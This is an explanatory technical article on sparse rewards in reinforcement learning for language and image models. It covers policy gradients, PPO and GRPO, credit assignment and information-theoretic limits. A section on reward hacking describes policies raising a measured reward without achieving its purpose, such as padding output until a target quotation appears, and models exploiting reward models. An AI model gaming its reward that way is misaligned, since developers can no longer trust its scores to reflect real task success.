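# Sparse rewards in reinforcement learning for text, image and video generation: causes, remedies and side effects

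## How generative models are trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to earn more. AI companies use it as a late stage in building generative models, the systems that write text or produce images and video. By then a language model has learned to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, and it has usually learned to imitate a smaller set of good answers. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the model's own answers, without any example answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates its large-scale use on language models to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that reinforcement learning could greatly improve a model's mathematical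 reasoning.

The model usually receives a score only once, when its output is complete, and on a hard task most outputs may earn no reward. Researchers call such a reward sparse. A single score for an answer of several thousand words does not show which steps earned it, and a model whose answers never earn a reward has nothing to learn from. Remedies range from estimating the value of unfinished outputs to rewarding novelty, and nearly all of them change some part of a common training procedure.

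### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To apply reinforcement learning, researchers treat text generation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. The action is the next token, which the model picks from its whole vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3). The next state is the current state plus that token, and the process stops when the model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. The model being trained is the policy, a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over the next action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ are the model's adjustable parameters. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy, with all its steps.

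In text generation, unlike in a board game or a robot's surroundings, the environment adds no randomness. Appending a given token always has the same result, so all the randomness comes from the policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the reward as zero at every step before the last and $R$ at the last, where $R$ depends on the prompt and the whole answer. Such a reward, given once for the completed output, is called an outcome reward.

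Many applications of reinforcement learning multiply a reward by a discount factor below 1 for each step of delay, so that distant rewards count for less. Language model training nearly always sets this factor to 1. With a factor of 0.999, the first token of a 1,000-token answer would get credit for only about 37% of the final reward, and training would favor shorter answers.

Since the reward comes only at the end, one can also treat the entire answer as a single action, which turns the problem into a contextual bandit, with one situation, one choice and one payoff. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes both this view and the token-by-token one. It also notes that a long conversation can involve more than 10,000 token choices, while the well-known game-playing systems of the 2010s made between 250 and 3,000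 moves per game.

For an image generator, each action is a denoising step instead of a token. The picture starts as pure noise, and each step removes some of it. Agents are models that work with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. An agent alternates turns with its tools, and each tool's reply becomes part of the next state.

### Verifiers and reward models

The number $R$ has two main sources. The first is a verifier, a program that checks the output. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes typical verifiers. For 26,000 mathematics questions, the verifier compared the model's final answer with a reference answer and returned 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, it ran the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because it found their correctness hard to determine.

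No such program exists for a poem or a piece of advice. There developers use a reward model, a trained network that scores complete outputs. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which answer is better, and fit the network so that preferred answers score higher. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_w) - r(y_l))}}$$

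where $r$ is the network's score. A lead of one point thus corresponds to a 73% chance of being the preferred answer. The judges need not be human. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared, four times each and in random order. Some developers skip the separate network and simply prompt a language model to grade the answers.

A verifier checks a narrow property exactly. A reward model can score any answer, but its score is an estimate, which is less reliable for answers unlike those in the model's training data.

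### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the average reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(y)]$, where $y$ is an answer sampled from the policy. Most machine learning improves a quantity by computing its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises it fastest. Here that seems impossible at first, because a test suite returns pass or fail and has no slope to follow. The way out is to differentiate the probabilities of the answers and leave the reward alone. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$,

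$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The REINFORCE algorithm, which dates from 1992, samples answers from the model, scores them, and changes the model's parameters so that each token of an answer becomes more probable in proportion to the answer's reward. It works with any reward that can be computed, because it uses only the reward's value and not how that value was computed.

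Its weakness is noise. Suppose a poor answer scores 10 and a good one 11. The update makes both more probable, the good one only slightly more so, and the difference emerges only after a great many samples. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, a number that does not depend on which answer came up. With $b = 10.5$ the poor answer counts as −0.5 and the good one as +0.5, and a single pair of samples already points the right way. The subtraction does not change the average update, because the probabilities of all possible answers always sum to 1:

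$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The usual baseline is the value $V(s)$, the reward to be expected on average if the policy continues from the partial output $s$. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value is simply the chance of ending up correct. The advantage of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average from the same starting point:

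$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In text the next state is certain once the token is known, so the advantage of any token before the last is just the change in value that it brings about. If a half-written solution would lead to the right answer 40% of the time, and the next token is a misplaced minus sign that cuts this to 10%, the advantage of that token is −0.3. Nobody can read such numbers off the final score. Training methods differ largely in how they estimate them.

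### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017, trains a second network to predict the value. This value network reads a partial output and estimates the final reward, and training corrects it as the true rewards come in. PPO then compares neighbouring predictions. With no discounting, the surprise at step $t$ is $\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and the estimated advantage is a weighted sum of this surprise and the later ones:

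$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$ ranges from 0 to 1. When $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel out and the estimate is $R - V(s_t)$, the actual outcome minus the network's prediction at step $t$. This estimate is unbiased but noisy. When $\lambda = 0$, the estimate relies on the network's prediction at the next step, which makes it less noisy but biased by the network's errors.

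PPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. It multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its probability when the rollout was sampled. Once that ratio leaves a set range, for example 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the advantage favours, the token no longer contributes to the gradient.

The value network requires a lot of memory and computation because it is usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the main alternative, notes that sparse rewards also make the network hard to train, since it must be accurate at every token when only the last one receives a score. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that long chains of reasoning make this harder, because the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a partial answer is a poor guide to the final one.

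Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the value network. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ rollouts and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. Groups of about 8 are common. DeepSeek used 64 rollouts per question in 2024 and 16 for its R1 models.

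If two of eight rollouts on the problem 17 × 24 give the correct answer, 408, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

| Rollout | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 408 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 3 | 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 308 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 5 | 406 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
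| 6 | 408 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 7 | 391 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 428 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Some software computes the standard deviation with seven in the denominator instead of eight, which gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. Either way, the advantages sum to zero. The update makes every token of rollouts 2 and 6 more probable and every token of the other six less probable, including those in correct intermediate steps of a wrong answer. *FIPO* (2026) notes that PPO instead gives each token its own signal.

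PPO's finer signal did not give it an advantage over GRPO when *DeepSeek-R1* compared the two methods on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda$ at 0.95, the default in most open-source software, and nearly caught up with $\lambda$ at 1. This fits the complaint about value networks, since PPO relies least on their intermediate predictions when $\lambda$ is 1. The comparison covers only one model and one task, and Yang and colleagues report that some researchers still see benefits in value networks for long tasks. Still, methods without value networks dominate current practice.

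*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified two flaws in GRPO's formula. One comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. If only one answer in a group of eight is correct, it receives an advantage of +2.65, while each success in an evenly split group receives +1. The other seven answers receive only −0.38 each, so the lopsided group's advantages total 5.3 in absolute size, against 8 for the even group. Without the division, the totals would be 1.75 and 4. The division therefore raises the lopsided prompt's weight from 44% to 66% of the even prompt's. This distortion is smaller than *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, suggests. The guide concludes that the formula puts most emphasis on prompts that are almost decided, which is true of the lone success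 but not of the group as a whole.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives an exact result for large groups, taken from earlier work. If $p$ is the policy's chance of answering a prompt correctly, GRPO without clipping performs gradient ascent on $2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}$ rather than on $p$ itself. This curve is steepest where $p$ is close to 0 or 1.

GRPO's other flaw is a length bias. It divides each rollout's update by the number of tokens, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens does. This can push the policy towards long wrong answers. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias may partly explain why DeepSeek's model wrote longer and longer answers during training, which many readers took as a sign of deeper reasoning. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions. In their experiments,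 it kept wrong answers from growing ever longer and did not reduce accuracy.

### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

All of these methods raise the measured reward, which is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Reward hacking means raising that reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. In a small example, Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular film quotation and rewarded any output that contained it. A policy can earn this reward more often by generating longer text until the quotation appears, so the researchers added a penalty for length.

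The most common general safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy, usually from the start of training, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the two distributions have moved apart. If the policy now gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the reference gave it 0.2, that token contributes log 4 ≈ 1.39 to the divergence. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO puts it directly into the training objective. DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.04 in 2024 and only 0.001 for R1. For R1, it also replaced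 the reference with the current policy every 400 steps, so that the policy could move a long way over the whole run.

Whether the penalty is still needed depends on where the reward comes from. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy's output close to such text. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based verifier removes this concern, and they set $\beta$ to zero, which also saves the memory and computation used by the reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent models that also drop the penalty. A verifier does not become less accurate as the policy changes, but it can still check the wrong thing. In the film quotation example, the string match was exact, but a rambling response would also have satisfied it.

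DeepSeek used no reward model for reasoning tasks in R1 because it had observed that models tend to exploit reward models during large-scale training. It had no alternative for general conversation, but it limited the preference-based reward to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

### Measuring success with pass@k

Researchers often report results as pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled outputs is correct. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

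$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A policy that solves 17 × 24 in a quarter of its attempts has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@8 of 90%. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which is what matters to a user who asks once. Reinforcement learning raised it from 15.6% to 77.9% for DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, and therefore that a GRPO group of eight contains a correct answer. For a problem that the policy solves once in 200 attempts, it is only about 4%. Liu and colleagues used pass@8 to judge whether untrained base models were ready for reinforcement learning, reasoning that a model that cannot sample a correct answer receives no signal from which to improve.

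## What makes a reward sparse, and how much one score can teach

Researchers call a reward "sparse" if it arrives only after the last token or if the policy rarely earns it. When a verifier scores only finished answers, the reward is sparse in the first sense for every problem. It is also sparse in the second sense for a problem that the policy solves once in 200 attempts, but not for one that it solves in a quarter of its attempts.

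A delayed reward arrives only after the last step, which makes it hard to work out how much each step contributed to the result (the credit assignment problem). A rare reward is one that very few rollouts earn, so it is hard to find any output worth reinforcing (the exploration problem).

### Delayed rewards and rare rewards

Papers use these terms loosely. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on language model agents, calls a reward sparse when it is zero at every step before the last. This definition covers only delay, but the paper attributes both problems to it. *MIRA* (2026), which describes an agent with a memory, uses "sparse" for rewards that come only on reaching a specific goal and defines "delayed" separately. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) does not distinguish the two. Its examples of "sparse and delayed" feedback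 are a pass-or-fail result for a program and a preference score for an answer. Both arrive late, but only the pass-or-fail result can also be rare.

When a reward model scores chat replies, every reply gets a number, and two replies to the same prompt nearly always get different numbers. The policy can therefore learn which reply was better, but not which sentence made the difference. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains the success of sparse rewards in training on human preferences partly by the fact that such scores, though sparse, are very informative. This success is less puzzling once we distinguish delayed rewards from rare ones, because these rewards are delayed but not rare.

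The reward from a mathematics verifier is delayed, and it can also be rare, depending on how often the policy solves the problem. If the policy succeeds half the time, only 0.8% of groups of eight rollouts will be all correct or all incorrect, and delay is the only difficulty. If it succeeds once in 1,000 tries, 99.2% of such groups will contain no correct answer, which makes the reward rare as well as delayed. The same program checks the answers in both cases, so rarity depends on the policy as well as the task, and a reward that is rare at the start of training may be common by the end.

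A preference score for a finished image resembles the chat case. Every image gets a score, so the reward is not rare, but it arrives only after the last denoising step. An image usually takes a few dozen of these steps, compared with thousands of tokens for a long answer, and each step changes the whole image.

A reward can also be rare without being delayed. Suppose a model must guess a secret number between 1 and 1,000 and answers with a single token. The score comes immediately, and only one action could have earned it, but a random guess has just a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

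| Reward | Delayed | Rare | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score for a chat reply | Yes | No | Credit assignment |
| Verifier, problem solved half the time | Yes | No | Credit assignment |
| Verifier, problem solved once in 1,000 tries | Yes | Yes | Exploration first, then credit assignment |
| Preference score for a finished image | Yes | No | Credit assignment |
| One-token guess at a secret number | No | Yes | Exploration |

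### Which of the two slows learning more

*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separates the two difficulties in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. An agent trained with REINFORCE chooses a velocity at each of $M$ time steps and tries to finish on a target. Its reward depends mostly on where it ends up and falls off like a bell curve around the target, with a small penalty for speed. A narrower bell makes the reward rarer, while a larger $M$ puts more actions between the start and the reward.

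Let $E$ be the squared distance between the agent's average end point and the target, measured in target widths. If the speed penalty is negligible, then over training time $\tau$

$$\frac{dE}{d\tau} = -c\, E\, e^{-E/2}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Near the target the exponential factor is close to 1, and the error shrinks by a steady fraction per unit of time. Further away the factor collapses. It is 0.135 at a distance of two widths ($E = 4$) and 0.0003 at four widths ($E = 16$), so doubling the distance makes relative progress about 400 times slower.

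The number of time steps does not appear in the equation, and in simulations it barely affected how long the agent took to learn. Delay had a milder effect, in that the agent first learned to reach the target and only later to take a straight path there. Vastola and Rajan also found that the agent can avoid the exponential slowdown by matching the breadth of its exploration to the remaining distance. Learning time then grows with the cube of the initial distance.

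This comparison probably understates the harm from delaying the reward. The derivation assumes enough episodes for chance variation to average out of the updates, but this noise is the main problem a delayed reward causes for REINFORCE. The reward also depends on the sum of the velocities, so a later step can make up for an earlier one, whereas a misplaced minus sign in a proof is harder to offset. Vastola and Rajan do not claim that the model covers all environments. They point out that each of its time steps has its own parameters, while a language model uses the same parameters for every token.

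Experiments on language models also support the point about rarity. In the film quotation task, Clay and colleagues used a pass-or-fail reward to train four models, as well as copies of them that had first practiced on examples of the quotation and so produced it more often. The quotation stayed the same throughout, so the delay before the reward hardly varied.

| Model | Success rate before and after, no practice | Success rate before and after, with practice |
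|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% |

The largest model fully learned the task with practice, but made no progress without it. However, no fixed starting success rate separates the tasks a model can learn from those it can't. On a problem from the 2025 AIME competition, a model that started at 3.9% reached only 10.2%, although Qwen2-7B had started lower on the quotation and mastered it.

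The same researchers then replaced the pass-or-fail reward with a score based on edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the quotation. The score still came only at the end, but reward was no longer rare, because the model earned partial credit for getting closer to the quotation. Qwen3-1.7B finished at nearly 50% instead of 10%. However, models that had practiced the quotation did worse with the edit distance than with the pass-or-fail reward, probably because an almost perfect quotation scored nearly as well as a perfect one.

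### How many bits a pass-or-fail reward carries

We can use information theory to measure how much a model can learn from one rollout. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

The argument begins with the policy gradient. The update from one rollout is the gradient of the rollout's log-probability multiplied by its advantage. The policy wrote the rollout itself, so the gradient contains no news about what the verifier will accept. All such news must come through the advantage. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman of that AI company puts this as an inequality:

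$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A)$$

The left side is the information the update $G$ provides about the unknown reward function $R$, given everything that happened before. The right side is the entropy of the advantage $A$, the average amount of information in that one number. Multiplying a long list of numbers by a single reward does not add information about the task, even when the update changes billions of parameters.

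The next premise concerns the size of $H$. A pass-or-fail reward has two possible values. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the reward carries on average at most

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and falls towards zero at both ends, where the result is hardly ever a surprise. Someone who shows the model a correct answer to which it had assigned probability $p$ gives it $-\log_2 p$ bits, which grows as $p$ falls.

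The last premise is that rollouts are long. Dividing by 10,000 tokens gives the final column below.

| Success rate $p$ | Bits from pass or fail | Bits from being shown the answer | Pass-or-fail bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 6.6 | 0.0000081 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10.0 | 0.0000011 |

A success carries far more information than a failure, which the averages don't show. At a success rate of 0.001, a success carries 10 bits, as much as being shown the answer, while a failure carries 0.0014 bits. On average, the policy must produce 1,000 rollouts, or 10 million tokens, to collect about 11 bits.

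Above $p = 0.5$, the formula for pass-or-fail feedback gives a higher value than the formula for being shown the answer, but only because the first averages over outcomes and the second describes a single outcome. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and these are also the true odds. Learning the right answer then provides 1.5 bits of information on average, while guessing one and hearing whether it was right provides 0.91 bits.

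Eight rollouts on one mathematics problem can provide at most 3.2 bits of information about the answer, compared with up to 8 bits if their results were independent. At most one final answer is right, so the eight verdicts have at most nine possible outcomes, because either one of up to eight different answers is right or none is.

If the formula matters in practice, training should go faster when success rates stay near 50%. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for keeping them there. When one or two of eight rollouts on a task succeeded, new rollouts started partway through a successful one; when six or seven succeeded, they started partway through a failed one. The model learned only from the new continuations. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model matched the ordinary method's best score after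 170 training steps instead of 300, and in half the time. This fits the formula but does not isolate its effect, because reusing the start of a rollout also saves computation and puts the policy in situations it might rarely reach by itself.

### What the estimates imply for large models

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares these figures with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Much of a text is predictable, so Ord estimates that the model learns about 3 bits from each token for most of pretraining. Thinking Machines estimates closer to 1 bit for typical datasets, which makes little difference to the comparison.

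For reasoning models, Ord assumes rollouts of more than 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. Agents need far more tokens. In one set of tests, OpenAI's o3 used about 16 million per task, including the text it read. Ord guesses that it wrote about a million of them, which would mean less than one bit per million tokens written. Ord concludes that the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

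Ord suggests that reinforcement learning still produces great depth in the tasks that companies choose to train on, but much less of the unplanned breadth that came with pretraining. This is a hypothesis, and Ord offers no measurement of breadth.

These figures assume that the model succeeds about half the time. A model without pretraining that guessed a one-token answer from a vocabulary of 128,000 would be right once in 128,000 tries, and each verdict would carry about 0.00014 bits. It would need slightly more than five tenfold improvements to become reliable. If each improvement took the same amount of computation, the model would spend about three-fifths of its training at success rates below 1%, where a rollout carries less than a tenth of a bit. That assumption is rough, since the known scaling laws for language models relate computation to prediction error and not to success rates,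 but the estimate shows why reinforcement learning comes after pretraining.

Thinking Machines used the same bound to make a testable prediction. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added parameters. If reinforcement learning supplies few bits, a small set should be able to hold them all. In one experiment, the company trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA for this model has 3 million parameters, and it performed as well as training the whole model. The company also counted 5.3 million rollouts in the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which produced a large gain on AIME. At one bit each, those rollouts supplied less than a megabyte of information about which answers were right.

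### Why a few bits can be enough

The R1-Zero figure can support opposite conclusions about sparse rewards, because the rewards contained little information but the model still improved a lot.

Part of the explanation is that the bound limits how much information a score conveys, not how much a model can improve from it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives the example of choosing among finished training runs. Picking one of eight conveys at most 3 bits and picking one of two at most 1 bit, but that single bit may separate a perfect model from a poor one. Similarly, a pretrained model may already have both a sound method and a careless one for a type of problem, and a few verdicts can be enough to make it favor the sound one.

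The bits also differ in how relevant they are to the task. Most of what a model learns by predicting the next token has no bearing on whether it can solve an equation. Ord concedes this point, giving the exact wording of a hasty internet comment as an example. A verifier's verdict concerns only success. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) add in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that repeated sampling separates signal from noise, because features that help an answer succeed consistently correlate with high rewards, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. A model that imitates a written solution has no rewards to distinguish these features, so it must treat every token as equally worth copying.

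Morris and colleagues tested this idea by training only 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a model with 7.6 billion parameters. The model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when those numbers were trained with reinforcement learning, but only 83% when they were trained by imitating example solutions. The reported starting score was 76%, but the paper elsewhere lists an untrained score of 88% from earlier work, so the gain may be smaller than it looks. In a separate run on harder problems, the average over six maths tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all parameters were trainable. The 13 numbers could only adjust the model along directions already present in its weights, and they note that the Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Both points suggest that the model had most of the ability before this training and that the rewards brought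 it out.

Reinforcement learning runs often take few updates and can use few bits of information, but they can still require a lot of computation. Qwen2-7B made no visible progress on the film quotation for 40 steps and then learned it. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, ordinary GRPO training reached its best scores after 230 to 410 steps. With the 32-billion-parameter model, however, each step took 512 rollouts and nearly 40 minutes on 32 processors, and the run needed 268 hours to reach its best score.

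The one-bit limit applies to pass-or-fail rewards used in a policy gradient. Thinking Machines says it is not a fundamental property of reinforcement learning. An agent that also learned to predict its tools' replies could extract far more information from each rollout. A preference score with 16 distinguishable levels could carry up to 4 bits, and separate pass-or-fail verdicts on 100 steps could carry up to 100, although more bits do not guarantee easier learning. Written comments can also carry more than one bit. In an example from *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025), a learner guesses coin tosses. Feedback of "match" or "miss" gives it one bit, while a remark that the coin seems to favor tails can give it much more. Ord allows for such richer rewards but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a score for partial success.

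None of these replies applies to a policy that never succeeds. Its results are certain in advance, so $H(0) = 0$ and a pass-or-fail reward gives it no information. The information argument is strongest in this case, and it explains why reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time and why practice on a few examples rescued Qwen3-8B. It gives no reason to expect slow learning once successes are common, because it counts the bits a score can provide but not the bits the task requires.

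The count also leaves out delay. At a success rate of 50%, a rollout of 100 tokens and one of 10,000 tokens both yield one bit. GRPO applies that bit equally to every token, and the longer rollout has a hundred times as many tokens that may have had nothing to do with the result.

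## Which step earned the reward

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, but a step's true advantage is the change in value it causes. An example with known probabilities shows how much the two differ.

### An example with known credit

Suppose a model writes a program in 100 steps, and only step 40 matters. At that step, the model chooses between two algorithms and picks the right one half the time. At each of the other 99 steps, it chooses between equally good alternatives, such as two names for a variable. The verifier then runs the program on a few random inputs. The program passes with probability 0.8 if it uses the right algorithm and 0.2 if it uses the wrong one.

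Before step 40 the value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The right choice raises it to 0.8 and the wrong one lowers it to 0.2, so the true credit for step 40 is +0.3 or −0.3. Every other step leaves the value unchanged and deserves 0. Uniform credit instead subtracts the average reward of 0.5 from the outcome and gives the result to all 100 steps, which makes +0.5 each for a pass and −0.5 each for a failure. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, here 0.5, which would double these numbers.)

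| Step | True credit | Uniform credit | Average of uniform credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right algorithm at step 40 | +0.3 | +0.5 in 80% of rollouts, −0.5 in 20% | +0.3 |
| Wrong algorithm at step 40 | −0.3 | +0.5 in 20% of rollouts, −0.5 in 80% | −0.3 |
| Any other step | 0 | +0.5 in 50% of rollouts, −0.5 in 50% | 0 |

Uniform credit is therefore correct on average but wrong in every individual rollout. It always pushes the 99 irrelevant steps in some direction, and one time in five it has the wrong sign at step 40. These errors cancel over enough rollouts, so the problem is variance.

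### Why the noise grows with length

To see how many rollouts are enough, suppose each step has its own parameter, which sets the odds between its two options. When the options are equally likely, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for one and −0.5 for the other. Multiplying by uniform credit gives an update of 0.25 in one direction or the other at every step. At step 40 these updates average 0.15 towards the right algorithm. At the other steps they average zero, but their squares add up. For a solution of $T$ steps, the number of rollouts that must be averaged before the noise is as small as the signal is

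$$n = \frac{0.25^2\, T - 0.15^2}{0.15^2}$$

| Steps in the solution | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 27 |
| 100 | 277 |
| 1,000 | 2,777 |

If each step received its true credit, every rollout would give an update of exactly 0.15 at step 40 and zero elsewhere, so one rollout would be enough at any length. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) describes the same mechanism in language models. The gradient is a sum over tokens, and the variance of that sum grows with the number of tokens, as in a random walk. The final reward multiplies every term.

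If each step had its own parameter, as in Vastola and Rajan's model, noise at the other steps would not slow learning at step 40. This helps explain why the number of steps hardly mattered in that model. The steps in a language model share parameters, so a random push towards one variable name can also disturb the choice of algorithm.

The linear growth also depends on the steps being independent. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about 100 times worse over 100 turns than in a single turn. But it also warns that no universal multiplier exists, because the variance depends on the baseline and on how the gradients of different steps correlate.

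In the example, the only noise comes from the verifier's choice of inputs, but real solutions have another source. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) points out that an agent can take the right action and still fail because of a mistake many turns later. It adds that actions the policy rarely takes can produce disproportionately large gradients, which amplify the noise.

### What the noise does in training

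Successful solutions often contain errors that did not make the final answer wrong, and uniform credit rewards these errors too. In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 mark such errors in successful rollouts from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model during its first 50 GRPO updates. They counted between 1,942 and 3,119 faulty tokens at each checkpoint. One geometry solution from a larger model contained broken formulas, fragments of Korean and the word "Daisy" before the correct answer. Each of these tokens received the same advantage as the whole solution, +2.65, which is the value for a single success among eight rollouts.

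The counts alone do not show that training makes errors more common, because failed rollouts also contain faulty tokens, and the update makes those less probable. If an error has no effect on the outcome, the increases and decreases in its probability cancel on average, as they do for the variable names in the example. But a particular stray word may appear only once, and if that is in a successful rollout, no decrease offsets the increase.

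Lou and colleagues compared uniform credit with exact step-by-step credit in an artificial task where the quality of each action was known. Exact credit did better in every setting. The advantage grew with longer sequences, fewer good actions and smaller groups.

Their remedy, TACO, reduces the positive credit of tokens that were far less probable than the policy would expect in their context. It flags a token of probability $p$ when

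$$\log \frac{1}{p} > H + \log 100$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution. If the policy is almost certain what comes next, this catches tokens with a probability below about 1%. If it is evenly torn between 100 options, the threshold falls to 0.01%, which leaves room for exploration. Flagged tokens lose up to 90% of their credit. Across four models, TACO raised the average score on eight mathematics and science tests by 2.2 to 3.2 points over GRPO. Cutting the credit of randomly chosen tokens at the same rate gave the smallest model an average of only 27.0, compared with 31.7 for TACO, so the benefit depends on which tokens lose credit.

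Finding which step earned the reward should be harder in tasks with many turns than in single answers, because they are longer. Zhang estimates that a hard competition problem takes 10,000 to 30,000 tokens in one turn, while a software repair task on SWE-bench takes 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Zhang also cites agents that learned to repeat the same safe actions when they received only a final reward.

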